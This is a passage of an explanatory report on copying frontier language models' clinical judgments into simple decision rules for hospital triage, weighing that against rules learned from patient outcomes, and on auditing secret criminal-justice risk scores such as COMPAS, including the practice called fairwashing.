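If nobody recorded a symptom, the tree-based tool counts it as absent. In the simulated conversations, 78% of the answers to its questions were "no", and the researchers couldn't tell how many of these meant "not recorded".

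A rule that reads a blank as a normal finding is dangerous because it will tend to underestimate the risk for the sickest patients. In Rowe and colleagues' full set of records, 1.76% of the children had an important brain injury. Leaving out the children with missing entries would have cut that to 0.88%, so information was missing more often for the injured children. Staff may have had less time to fill in forms for them, and an unconscious child can't report a headache.

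AgentScore's checklists have the same weakness, while SemTree's "unknown" branch avoids it.

### Contraindications and exceptions

A tree can lose an exception that applies to few patients, just as it can lose a rare emergency. If 20 of the 50 patients in a leaf are allergic to the recommended drug, the majority vote still recommends it for all 50.

Scoring by points makes this worse. Suppose a checklist recommends a drug to anyone who meets two of four criteria. A patient who is allergic to the drug but meets all four still gets the recommendation. Adding "no allergy" as a fifth criterion wouldn't help, because the patient already has enough points without it. A contraindication has to rule out the drug regardless of the score, so it must be checked separately before the points are added up.

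*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a design that keeps such conditions explicit. An LLM extracts the facts a guideline needs from the patient's record, and a fixed program then works through the guideline's branches. The same facts always lead to the same decision, so a reviewer can check that a contraindication has its own branch. The LLM can still misread the record, in which case the program would apply the guideline to incorrect facts.

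### Deferral

A plain decision tree assigns every patient to a leaf and returns that leaf's answer, even if the leaf's training cases were split 26 to 24.

A surrogate can learn to defer only if the teacher's recorded answers include deferrals, and LLMs differ widely in when they defer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) presented 50 invented patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of their facts revealed, making 200 situations. In each, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 situations. Qwen asked for another fact in half of the cases where it already had all of them. A surrogate's caution would therefore depend heavily on which LLM the hospital copied.

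Giving a model more options doesn't necessarily make it safer. Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only the choice to diagnose or abstain. Adding the option to ask replaced 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses with correct ones or referrals, but Qwen also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses. The overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed.

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), three clinicians worked through 50 simulated triage conversations and tended to settle on an urgency level later than the LLMs did. A surrogate that copied one of those LLMs would learn from that LLM's early decisions.

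When engineers collect the teacher's answers, they should offer "refer to a clinician" as one of the options. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that even highly accurate LLMs often fail to abstain on medical questions when they are uncertain. Giving them an explicit option to abstain helped, while using a larger model made little difference.

If the teacher replies in prose, someone also has to decide what counts as a deferral. In one case from *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), two LLM judges read a model's reply as advice to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. The case called for an urgent recommendation, and a clinician read the same reply as a failure to decide.

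### Calibrated risk

A risk estimate is calibrated if, among patients given a risk of 10%, about 10% have the condition. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite earlier reports that LLMs are poorly calibrated when they make clinical decisions alone, so a surrogate that copies an LLM's judgments may be poorly calibrated too.

A tree can also make risk estimates less well calibrated. It gives every patient in a leaf the same risk, which would be 40% in the earlier leaf of 50. This is the share of patients the teacher called emergencies, which may differ from the share who turn out to need urgent care. If engineers count each emergency ten times, the software may report a risk of 200/230, or 87%, unless they undo the weighting afterwards.

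Calibration also affects deferral, because a hospital can't sensibly refer "all patients with a risk between 5% and 30%" if the percentages are wrong. *ConfTriage* (2026), a system for judging whether lung nodules are cancerous, attaches a calibrated probability to an LLM's judgment and refers selected cases to a specialist.

### What an urgency level leaves out

Heerschap and colleagues ran their comparison to demonstrate SAFE-Triage, a framework for testing triage tools that talk to patients. It combines clinician scores, automatic measures, LLM scores and simulations of dangerous diseases. The clinicians rate 13 aspects of each case from 1 to 6, including whether the tool asked enough questions, made the right diagnosis and gave staff a complete summary.

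The simulations show why a correct urgency level isn't enough. The researchers ran 20 simulations for each of 12 patients with a stroke, a heart attack or a blood clot in the lungs. The tree-based tool's most common urgency level matched the nurses' for 8 of the 12 patients, compared with 6 for GPT-5.2. But the tree-based tool named the right condition in only 45% of its runs, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 wrote the diagnoses for both tools, so the tree-based tool's narrower yes-or-no questions are a likely reason for the difference.

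Clinicians rated the tree-based tool lower than GPT-5.2 for asking enough questions (4.08 vs. 5.18) and for prudence, which covers admitting uncertainty (4.85 vs. 5.91). They knew which tool they were rating, which may have influenced their scores.

The automatic measures were a poor substitute for the clinicians' judgement. The tree-based tool's text scored better on a standard readability formula, but clinicians found GPT-5.2's text clearer. The tree-based tool was also more consistent, yet it under-triaged more. Across 20 repeats of each of 40 written cases, it gave the same urgency level every time a case was repeated, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common level 85% of the time.

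None of the 13 aspects covers whether patients who go home are told which changes in their condition mean they should come back. A rule that outputs only an urgency level can't give this advice, so a hospital would have to print it beside each non-urgent answer and test separately whether patients receive it.

### Making missed emergencies cost more

The PECARN network's own rule for head injuries shows how well weighting errors by their severity can work. Its researchers used an ordinary greedy tree algorithm on largely the same children as Rowe and colleagues, but counted a missed injury as 500 times worse than a false alarm (Jones and Patrick, 2010, *When is it safe to forego a CT in kids*). At that weight, a leaf of the tree predicts injury if more than about 0.2% of its patients are injured.

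The finished rule has six warning signs for children under two and six for older children, and a child is low-risk only if none is present. In a test on 8,627 children, it flagged all 25 injured children under two and 61 of the 63 injured older children. The rule had no teacher, so these figures measure its accuracy against outcomes. The comparison with Rowe and colleagues' models isn't exact because their study excluded children with signs of a skull fracture, whose injuries are easier to predict.

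The trade-off is that the rule raises many false alarms. According to the *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury*, it correctly cleared only 53.7% of the uninjured children under two and 58.2% of the older ones. Only about one in 40 to 45 flagged children had an important injury. False alarms can do harm by leading to unnecessary CT scans. Jones and Patrick cite an estimate that one in every 1,000 to 5,000 head CT scans causes a fatal cancer.

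The rule also performed well on new patients. NICHD, the American institute for child health, describes a 2024 study in which the rule identified 168 of 170 injured children aged two and over. It cleared 6,017 children in that age group, including the two it missed, neither of whom needed neurosurgery, according to Medical Xpress (2024). By contrast, Rowe and colleagues' simpler test cleared any child who was fully alert and had no sign of a skull fracture, and about 1 in 208 of the children it cleared had an important injury.

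A hospital can decide what share of emergencies the rule must catch and then choose the rule that meets this target with the fewest false alarms, so it doesn't have to guess the right weight. *Group Probability-Weighted Tree Sums for Interpretable Modeling of Heterogeneous Data* (2022) compares decision trees for injured children this way, at catch rates of 92%, 94%, 96% and 98%. For a surrogate, the target would be a share of the cases the teacher labels as emergencies.

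*ConfidentCare* (2016) describes an algorithm for planning breast cancer screening that builds such a limit into the decision tree. The algorithm labels the leaves so that a deliberately pessimistic estimate of missed cases stays below a set limit, and it reports when no such tree is possible. A pessimistic estimate is useful because emergencies are rare, so few cases are available for measuring how many a rule catches. The PECARN rule caught all 25 injured children under two, but the confidence interval for its true catch rate went down to 86.3%.

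### Red flags and a "refer" leaf

A mandatory red-flag list comes before the tree and sends anyone with a listed sign straight to urgent care. Because the list only adds alarms, it can't miss an emergency that the tree would have caught. The minimum leaf size doesn't limit it either, since a clinician can list a sign that appears in few records or none. The PECARN rule works much like this, because any one of its signs is enough to raise an alarm. But someone has to check every item for every patient. A red flag for a stiff neck would rarely have helped the woman with suspected meningitis if the tool had asked about it in only 2 of 20 conversations.

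A "refer" leaf gives the tree a third answer besides "urgent" and "ordinary". Suppose a missed emergency costs 10 points, a false alarm 1 point and a referral to a clinician 0.3 points. For the leaf with 20 emergencies and 30 ordinary patients, the costs are:

- calling everyone ordinary: 20 × 10 = 200
- calling everyone urgent: 30 × 1 = 30
- referring everyone: 50 × 0.3 = 15

Referral is the simplest choice. If the tree referred the patients in all five leaves of this kind, clinicians would see 250 of the 10,000 patients. Among the other 9,750, the tree would miss none of the teacher's emergencies, and its fidelity would be 99.5%. A hospital should report that figure together with the share of patients referred, because referring more patients can always raise a rule's fidelity.

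The PECARN rule also has a middle option. A child with altered consciousness or signs of a skull fracture should have a scan. If a child has only one of the other warning signs, the risk is below 1%, and the clinician and parents choose between a scan and observation.

### Asking the teacher about unfamiliar cases

A tree can send uncertain cases back to the teacher instead of referring them to a clinician. In an October 2026 study by Ceder and colleagues, a robot's tree did this until GPT-6 Luna had confirmed a rule in two episodes. Over 200 simulated warehouse layouts, calls to the LLM fell from 1.8 per layout in the first 25 to 0.1 in the last 25.

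Without the LLM, the trained trees did about as well as hand-written rules for the same task, which ended 18 of 20 new layouts correctly. These results measure task success, not fidelity, and the study involved no patients.

The design would protect patients with rare emergencies only if the tree had no well-confirmed rule that fit them. Suppose the teacher has confirmed the rule "normal oxygen and no chest pain means ordinary" many times. The tree would then label a patient with an unusual emergency who fits that description "ordinary", without sending the case to the teacher. A hospital could reduce this risk by also sending the teacher a random sample of the cases that the tree would otherwise handle alone. A 5% sample would include, on average, one of the 20 cases of each rare kind among 10,000 patients.

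A rule can also be wrong even if the teacher confirms it. GPT-6 Luna taught the robot to wait whenever a moving pedestrian blocked its route. A simple check of the robot's progress rated this rule as good almost every time, because the pedestrians usually walked on. When the researchers replayed the episodes without the waiting, they found that many of the waits were unnecessary or harmful. The system then dropped the rule, although the LLM taught it again in some repeated trials.

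Many patients get better whatever the triage desk decides, so a bad triage rule could look successful. A hospital can't replay a patient's visit with a different decision to test the rule, so it would need clinicians to review a sample of cases.

When the robot tree runs alone, it carries on by default, which would also be unsafe in medicine. A triage tool with the same default would send an unfamiliar patient to the waiting room. A clinical version should instead call a clinician whenever no rule fits and the teacher is unavailable.

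## Is it better to copy the model or to learn from patient outcomes?

A hospital can label its past patients with the frontier model's answers or with what happened to them afterwards, such as whether they needed intensive care within a day. It can fit the same kind of one-page rule to either set of labels. If it has good records of outcomes, it may have no reason to copy a model.

### The case against copying

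Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the first full case against copying. Her main target was the practice of keeping a complex model in use and building a simple copy to explain it. She argued that:

- A perfect copy would make the original unnecessary, so any copy that people use as an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader can't tell which.
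- Engineers have to find the faults in two models instead of one.
- The complex model often has no advantage to begin with. When the data are structured and the variables meaningful, simple models are often about as accurate.

Her evidence for the last point includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, but reading the simple models helped the team find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. She also notes that COMPAS, a commercial criminal risk score with more than 130 inputs, is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes.

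The first objection is weaker when the surrogate replaces the teacher. Decisions then come from the printed rule, so its stated reasons are the real ones. But the surrogate copies the teacher's errors and adds its own. If copying lowers accuracy from 90% to 82%, as in the earlier example, a rule trained on outcomes only has to beat 82%.

Rudin's point about accuracy applies less well to free text, which LLMs read far better than simple models do. But a one-page rule can't read a triage note, whether it was fit to the LLM's judgments or to patient outcomes. The LLM's skill with text is therefore a better reason to keep using the LLM than to copy it.

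### When outcomes are a poor guide

The case for copying the model is strongest when patient outcomes are missing or late. The Thessaloniki hospital, for example, had no follow-up. Learning a rule for ten-year heart risk from outcomes requires ten years of follow-up, whereas Han and colleagues could ask their LLMs straight away.

Outcomes can also mislead because they depend on past treatment. Suppose 30% of patients with a warning sign would die without treatment, compared with 10% of other patients. Staff know the sign and treat these patients at once, which lowers their death rate to 8%. A rule fitted to deaths would then rank patients with the sign as safer than the rest. If triage staff followed the rule, these patients would lose the prompt treatment that lowered their death rate. An LLM that has learned from textbooks would probably still rate them as urgent.

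Engineers can partly avoid this by predicting "died or needed urgent treatment" instead of death alone. But staff decide who gets urgent treatment, so the rule would partly copy their judgment, including any habit of overlooking certain patients.

The two kinds of label also fail in different ways. Suppose that 10% of the patients in one leaf of a tree will deteriorate, and the hospital has outcomes for 20 of them. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 deteriorated, which would make the leaf look safe. With 200 patients, that chance is practically zero. A teacher can label 10,000 similar patients, but if it wrongly puts their risk at 3%, more labels won't correct the error.

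### What the comparisons show

No published study appears to have fitted the same rule once to an LLM's answers and once to outcomes for the same patients. Han and colleagues made the closest comparison, in which their formulas slightly outperformed a standard calculator on British volunteers. But that calculator was built on American outcomes, and one fitted to British outcomes might have outperformed the formulas.

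More evidence exists on rules that LLMs write. Qiu and colleagues compared their trees, built from rules by Qwen2.5-72B, with models trained only on labelled cases. The table gives accuracy on the diabetes data:

| Labelled cases | Tree from LLM-written rules | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 66.2% | 54.2% |
| 4 | 76.4% | 61.8% |
| 8 | 77.0% | 67.4% |
| 16 | 77.0% | 73.0% |
| 32 | 77.0% | 74.8% |

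The tree stopped improving after eight cases, while logistic regression was still catching up at 32. A tree that an LLM wrote without any labelled cases scored 72.9%, about the same as logistic regression trained on 16 cases. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) similarly found that trees LLMs wrote without training data beat trees learned from data on some small datasets.

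The LLM's knowledge therefore seems to help about as much as a few dozen labelled cases on tasks like these. With 100 or more cases, the methods trained on outcomes beat the LLM-written programs of Xu and colleagues on both of their medical tasks. A hybrid can do about as well as either approach. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues had an LLM propose checklists and used patient data to filter them, and the resulting checklists nearly matched models trained on outcomes alone. All these studies measured accuracy rather than fidelity.

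### A teacher that knows the score but doesn't follow it

Copying also assumes that the teacher model's answers reflect the knowledge it contains. Heston and Hwang (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*. The revised Geneva score estimates the chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. It assigns points for eight findings. A total of 0 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 10 is intermediate and 11 or more is high. For example, a 72-year-old (1 point) with active cancer (2), pain in one leg (3) and a heart rate of 104 (5) scores 11, which is high risk.

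The researchers first listed the findings without naming the score and asked the model how many points each deserved. It gave the exact published points all 20 times, including 10 times when they reworded and reordered the list.

They then described each of the 384 possible combinations of findings as a patient and asked for a one-word rating (low, intermediate or high). One wording stated whether each finding was present or absent. The other listed only the findings that were present and added that the rest were absent. They ran each wording twice, for a total of 1,536 queries.

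| Result | Present and absent findings listed | Only present findings listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings that matched the score | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-risk patients rated low | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Same rating in both runs | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| Correct total, when the model gave one for a Geneva score | 52.8% | 91.8% |

The model usually identified the relevant score, naming a Geneva score 91% of the time when it showed its reasoning. Its ratings were sometimes inconsistent, as adding a risk factor lowered the rating in 2% to 3% of comparisons. Because the ratings were compared with the score rather than with whether patients had clots, a low rating doesn't prove under-triage.

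For a hospital collecting labels, the wording could matter more than the tree algorithm. A surrogate that perfectly reproduced the answers to the first wording would rate about a quarter of the high-risk patients as low-risk. Software would also naturally produce that wording from a database with a yes-or-no field for each finding.

The changes between runs also limit fidelity, because no fixed rule could match more than 86.7% of the answers to the first wording or 88.5% of those to the second. Some contradictions are easier to remove, because engineers can prevent the surrogate from lowering its estimate of a patient's risk when a risk factor is added.

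The study also measures, in effect, how far a model's judgments can differ from a rule it writes. Combining the points the model gave with the published cut-offs would produce the Geneva score, whose fidelity to the model was only 41.7% or 62.6%. When a validated score exists, a hospital should use it rather than copy an LLM's impression of it.

### Multiple choice can change the label

The easiest way to collect labels is to make the teacher choose from a list, but this can change its answer. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers). The tool had to pick one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department. The 64 answers covered four written cases, each describing an asthma attack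 or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same study's 60 basic cases to six LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
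| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Like a patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than six points, but under-triage tripled between the best and worst formats. For every "missed" emergency in the free-text answers to patient-style messages, the judges read the model's advice as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The models had typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a test was abnormal or symptoms got worse.

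In a separate test on one asthma case, some models did much worse when they answered with a letter instead of free text. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the matching letter only 4 times in 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recommended it in all 25 free-text answers but never chose the matching letter. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* looked for the cause inside three small open models, using the same bank of 60 cases. With patient-style messages, Gemma 3 4B got 55.0% right when answering by letter and 71.7% in free text. Gemma 3 12B fell from 81.7% by letter to 71.7% in free text. Qwen3-8B also did 6.7 points worse in free text, though that difference could be due to chance. Reassigning the four letters at random raised Gemma 3 4B's letter score to 69.8%, so its low score was partly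 due to how the letters were originally assigned.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect emergencies from the models' internal activity. While a model was reading the case, the classifiers reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 with either format. When the model chose a letter, the AUROC was 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53, close to chance, for Qwen. Information about the emergency was therefore present while the models read the case, but this doesn't prove that they used it.

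Before labelling thousands of records, engineers should give the teacher model a few hundred in both multiple-choice and free-text formats, shuffling the answer letters, and have clinicians read the cases where the answers differ. They should also save any conditions in the free-text answers. By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages made going to hospital depend on something the model didn't know, such as a blood sugar reading. A single-letter answer omits that condition, which a decision tree could use as its next question.

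The teacher model's labels can also depend on remarks that the rule doesn't use as input. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in borderline cases, a comment from family or friends playing down the symptoms raised the rate of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Engineers could delete such remarks before the teacher model labels the cases, or make them a feature of the rule.

### Letting the model read and the rules decide

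In several of these tests, the models' knowledge was right but their final answer was wrong. A third option is to have a language model extract the facts from the record and leave the decision to fixed rules. This approach needs no teacher verdicts, so fidelity doesn't apply, but the hospital has to run a language model for every patient.

*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested the idea on 1,200 invented emergency cases and six clinical scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, marked each fact as present, absent or unknown and quoted the note as evidence. Ordinary code then worked out which total scores were still possible.

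The HEART score for chest pain, for example, counts 0 to 3 points as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. If a note documents 2 points but not the result of a heart-damage blood test worth up to 2 more, the total could be from 2 to 4. The patient could be at low or moderate risk, so the code prompts for the result. If the note documents 0 points, the test can't change the category, so the code doesn't prompt for it.

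| Method | Correct category | Under-triage | Questions per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 reads, code decides | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| The same, but unknown counts as normal | 91.2% | 8.5% | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 handles the whole case | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.99 |

These figures measure accuracy against the correct score category. They come from tests in which the simulated clinician answered correctly, though one blood test was sometimes not yet available. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the code was right 87.0% of the time and Opus 5.5 was right 83.5% of the time. Opus 5.5 also answered too early in 2.7% of these cases, which the code never did. On messier notes, however, Opus 5.5 scored 99.8%, compared with 98.6% for the version with Haiku.

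Opus 5.5 thus did far better than Opus 4.8 had done on the Geneva score, but it could run a calculator and ask questions, so the newer model may not be the main reason for the improvement. Without such help, LLMs find it hard to recognise when information is insufficient. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tested each of eight models only on scores that the model had explained correctly. According to Vera Zúñiga's summary, the models chose a category when the available information did not yet determine it and abstained when it did.

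Real notes are less complete than the invented ones. Only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to determine the category, and only 13% did for the HEART score. A hospital that used this design would need someone to answer the questions.

### Carrying out a whole guideline

Treatment guidelines are longer than scores and have more branches. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, from October 2026, tested the same division of work on them with a system called MedDEx. For lung cancer, it works in three steps:

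1. A language model extracts facts from the record, including the type of tumour, its size and spread, any mutation that a drug can target, earlier treatment and contraindications.
2. A fixed program calculates the cancer's stage from the size of the tumour, the lymph nodes involved and any distant spread. It then checks a list of conditions in order to choose one of nine treatment situations.
3. The language model writes a treatment plan using only the part of the guideline for that situation.

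In one case, a surgeon had already removed a 1.8 cm tumour with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and one lymph node contained cancer. The program calculated the right stage and chose post-surgical treatment, and the plan included the same drug as the clinician's. A rival system missed the cancerous lymph node.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped to write the program, and the researchers checked it, but no independent clinicians did. The models that read the records were much smaller, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The rivals included single prompts, document search and teams of models that debate each case. The table gives results for one small model per test:

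| Test and language model | Best other method | MedDEx |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusions from 440 guidelines (Qwen3-8B) | 83.7 | 96.3 |
| Multiple choice from 53 decision trees (Qwen3-8B) | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| Exact lung cancer stage (Qwen2.5-7B, English records) | 10.2 | 26.9 |
| Lung cancer plan, correct stage supplied (same) | 52.9 | 65.5 |
| Lung cancer plan from the record alone (same) | 49.2 | 57.6 |

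All the scores are out of 100 and measure accuracy against a guideline or a clinician's stage or plan. MedDEx also needed only about two model calls per multiple-choice question, while one of the debating teams needed about 21.

The clearest evidence for fixed rules comes from a test in which every method received the same facts and the correct stage. The rule-based program chose the same treatment situation as the clinician in 79.9% of cases. A language model with the guideline's entry rules in its prompt matched the clinician's choice in 59.5%, and asking it to reason step by step or showing it worked examples didn't help. A frontier model might close much of this gap, but the study didn't test one in this role.

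Most of the remaining staging errors come from reading the record. MedDEx got the tumour category right in 52.5% of the English cases, the lymph nodes in 70.8% and distant spread in 67.4%. If these errors were independent, all three would be right about 25% of the time, close to the actual 26.9%. Many staging errors did little harm to the plan. When the model worked out the stage itself, exact staging fell to 8.1%, but the final plan's score fell by only 1.3 points.

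The program depends heavily on receiving facts in a fixed form. When it instead received a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage, its agreement with the clinician's treatment situation fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. MedDEx fills some missing values with defaults, and the researchers didn't test a version that stops and asks for them.

### Training a small model for triage

A fourth option is to give up readable rules and train a small language model on the hospital's own triage decisions. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, using about 117,000 records from a children's hospital labelled with the nurses' ESI levels. On 353 test patients, the trained model disagreed with the nurses 25.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 without that training.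 But it placed 6.25% of patients at level 3 or a less urgent level when the nurses had chosen level 2, compared with 2.28% for GPT-4o, or about 22 children against 8. GPT-4o made fewer of these errors largely because it over-triaged half of the patients. These figures measure agreement with the nurses, and physicians who reviewed the first 100 cases agreed with the nurses' level in only 74.

### When is each option the stronger choice?

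Learning from outcomes works better when the hospital records them reliably, they arrive soon and past treatment hasn't distorted them. If the answers to a question are fairly evenly split, about a hundred labelled cases may be enough to do better than an LLM's general knowledge. Rare emergencies require far more patients, because the data must include enough emergencies to learn from. The PECARN rule for children's head injuries suited this approach because its researchers had data on tens of thousands of children and a clear outcome.

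Copying a model makes more sense than learning from outcomes when outcomes are missing, years away or misleading, and nobody has already published a good score. The model should first have proved more accurate than current practice on some of the hospital's own patients, and its answers should be stable when the wording and format change. Staff also have to be able to check the rule's features by hand. If most of the model's accuracy comes from reading the clinical note, a one-page rule will lose that accuracy.

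If a trusted guideline or score already exists and the hard part is finding the facts in the record, it is better to have a language model extract the facts and then apply fixed rules to them. A small model on the hospital's own computers may be enough for short notes, but the lung cancer results suggest that long records need a stronger one. Fine-tuning suits a hospital that has many thousands of decisions by its own staff, wants to reproduce them and doesn't need to read the rule. The hospital should still check separately for under-triage.

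A hospital with some patient outcomes can fit one rule to the model's judgments and another to the outcomes, then choose between them by comparing both on the same held-out patients. For a yes-or-no question, only the patients on whom the two rules disagree affect the comparison. If two equally accurate rules disagreed on 30 of 300 patients, one of them would be right about 21 or more of those 30 by chance only about 4% of the time.

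## What does the evidence from criminal justice show?

Researchers can also inspect a score whose formula is kept secret by fitting one model to the score's judgments and another to real outcomes. Courts, police forces and probation services use scores like this to estimate the chance that a person will commit another crime (recidivism). The scores are formulas, not LLMs, so they are only indirect evidence about rules distilled from frontier models. But they show what researchers can learn about a score from a copy of it, and what can go wrong once a simple rule is in use.

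### Copying a secret score to inspect it

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a method for auditors who can't query a score. The auditors need only a table of people that lists some facts about each person, the score they received and what happened afterwards. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a readable model that predicts the score from the facts. This model is a surrogate, and the secret score is its teacher.
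2. Fit a second model of the same kind, on the same people and facts, that predicts the outcome, such as a new arrest within two years.
3. Subtract one from the other, fact by fact.

Both are additive models, like some of the surrogates in the 2022 audit, so each fact's contribution can be read separately. If sᵢ(x) is what fact i contributes to the surrogate when its value is x, and oᵢ(x) is what it contributes to the outcome model, the auditors look at:

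difference = sᵢ(x) − oᵢ(x)

A positive difference means the score assigns this value more risk than the outcomes justify. Tan and colleagues also calculate a 95% confidence interval for each difference, so auditors don't mistake noise for a finding. The subtraction wouldn't work with two decision trees, because they could have different splits in a different order.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a rule that other researchers had proposed for New York's stop-and-frisk programme, to estimate whether someone the police have stopped has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues used the rule to score 126,457 stops from 2012 and gave the surrogate 40 facts about each stop. The surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and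 1, and gave the other 37 facts a weight of zero. This was an easy test, since the rule is itself a simple sum.

Data from the Chicago police provided a harder test. The police had published the data behind a score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, and said that the score used 8 of the 16 facts in the data. The surrogate gave weight to those 8 and none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused facts, so those facts contained information about shootings that the police had chosen to leave out.

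### Where COMPAS departed from outcomes

COMPAS is a commercial American score that rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores and arrest records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, for a 2016 investigation into racial bias. Tan and colleagues applied their method to these records:

| Fact | How COMPAS compares with the outcomes |
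| --- | --- |
| Number of earlier offences | Similar over most of the range |
| Age | Similar from 20 to 70, but too low at 18 and 19, when the actual risk seems highest; also different above 70 |
| Race | Too high for African Americans, too low for white defendants |
| Sex | Too high for women, too low for men |

The outcomes are arrests, which may reflect discrimination. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcome model overstates their risk, and COMPAS is less accurate than the comparison shows.

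Some of these groups were also small. Only 3% of the records were for people aged 18 to 20, 0.5% for people over 70, and 19% for women. Tan and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the low scores at 18 and 19. In the outcomes, the effect of being very young depended strongly on sex, the type of charge and the length of stay in jail. A score that can't represent such combinations might compensate by lowering the estimated risk for all very young defendants.

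The main weakness of the audit is that the surrogate didn't copy COMPAS well. Its typical error was 2.0 points on the ten-point scale, which is often enough to move a defendant between the low (1–4), medium (5–7) and high (8–10) categories. A random forest, which can represent much more complicated patterns, did no better. The trees in the 2022 audit copied their teacher models' outputs for Broward County defendants far better, but they had every variable the teachers used.

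### A test for missing inputs

COMPAS might use facts that aren't in ProPublica's data, and Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. Suppose COMPAS uses a defendant's employment status, which helps to predict reoffending but isn't in the data. The surrogate will then mispredict some defendants' scores, and the outcome model will tend to mispredict whether those same defendants are arrested. The test therefore checks whether the two models' errors are correlated.

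The correlation was small but clearly above zero for COMPAS (0.10 to 0.13), and zero or very close to it for the other three scores tested. A shortage of data was less likely to explain why the surrogate copied COMPAS poorly. Adding 3,000 people with COMPAS scores reduced the surrogate's error only from 2.00 to 1.98 points, and training it on only 1,000 people raised the error to just 2.1.

The test can't detect every missing input. If COMPAS used a fact that raised people's scores but had nothing to do with reoffending, the surrogate would make more errors but the outcome model wouldn't, so the errors wouldn't be correlated. This is arguably the kind of input an auditor would most want to find.

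A hospital could use the same test on an LLM that reads triage notes. If a rule and the LLM tend to disagree about the same patients that an outcome model gets wrong, the LLM is probably using valuable information in the notes that the rule doesn't include.

Tan and colleagues included race and sex as inputs to their surrogates, even when the original score didn't use them. A surrogate without race would spread any racial bias across facts that can stand in for race, such as income and education, where it is harder to find. Engineers who distil an LLM could fit an extra copy that includes race and sex, for auditing only, alongside the rule that staff will use.

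### Fairwashing

An audit like this assumes that the person who makes the copy wants to find problems. A company can instead keep using an unfair model and explain it with a simple copy that looks fair, a practice that Aïvodji and colleagues named "fairwashing" in 2019. They showed that software can generate many rule lists that closely follow a model, then pick one that treats the groups more equally than the model does.

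This is possible because a copy needs to disagree with the model on only a few people to change a small group's results. Suppose a model labels 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 belong to a minority:

| | Majority flagged, of 800 | Minority flagged, of 200 | Gap | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 320 (40%) | 120 (60%) | 20 points | – |
| Copy A | 320 (40%) | 80 (40%) | None | 96% |
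| Copy B | 400 (50%) | 100 (50%) | None | 90% |

Copy A drops the flag for 40 members of the minority and agrees with the model about everyone else. Its fidelity is 96%, but a 20-point gap has disappeared. In general, if a group makes up a share s of the people and the copy's fidelity is f, changing answers only in that group can hide a gap of up to (1 − f)/s. For example, if the group makes up 10% of defendants, a copy with 98% fidelity could hide a 20-point gap.

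Measuring fidelity separately for each group would expose Copy A, which agrees with the model on 100% of the majority but only 80% of the minority, but not Copy B, which has 90% fidelity in both groups. Copy B adds 80 flags in the majority and removes 20 in the minority. To detect this, an auditor would need to compare the copy's flag rates with the original model's on the same people, which requires access to the original's answers.

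This problem, like Rudin's first objection to copying, disappears if the copy replaces the model. If an organisation publishes a one-page rule but still uses the model to make decisions, a patient or defendant who checks the rule is checking something that had no effect on their case.

### How well do language models predict reoffending?

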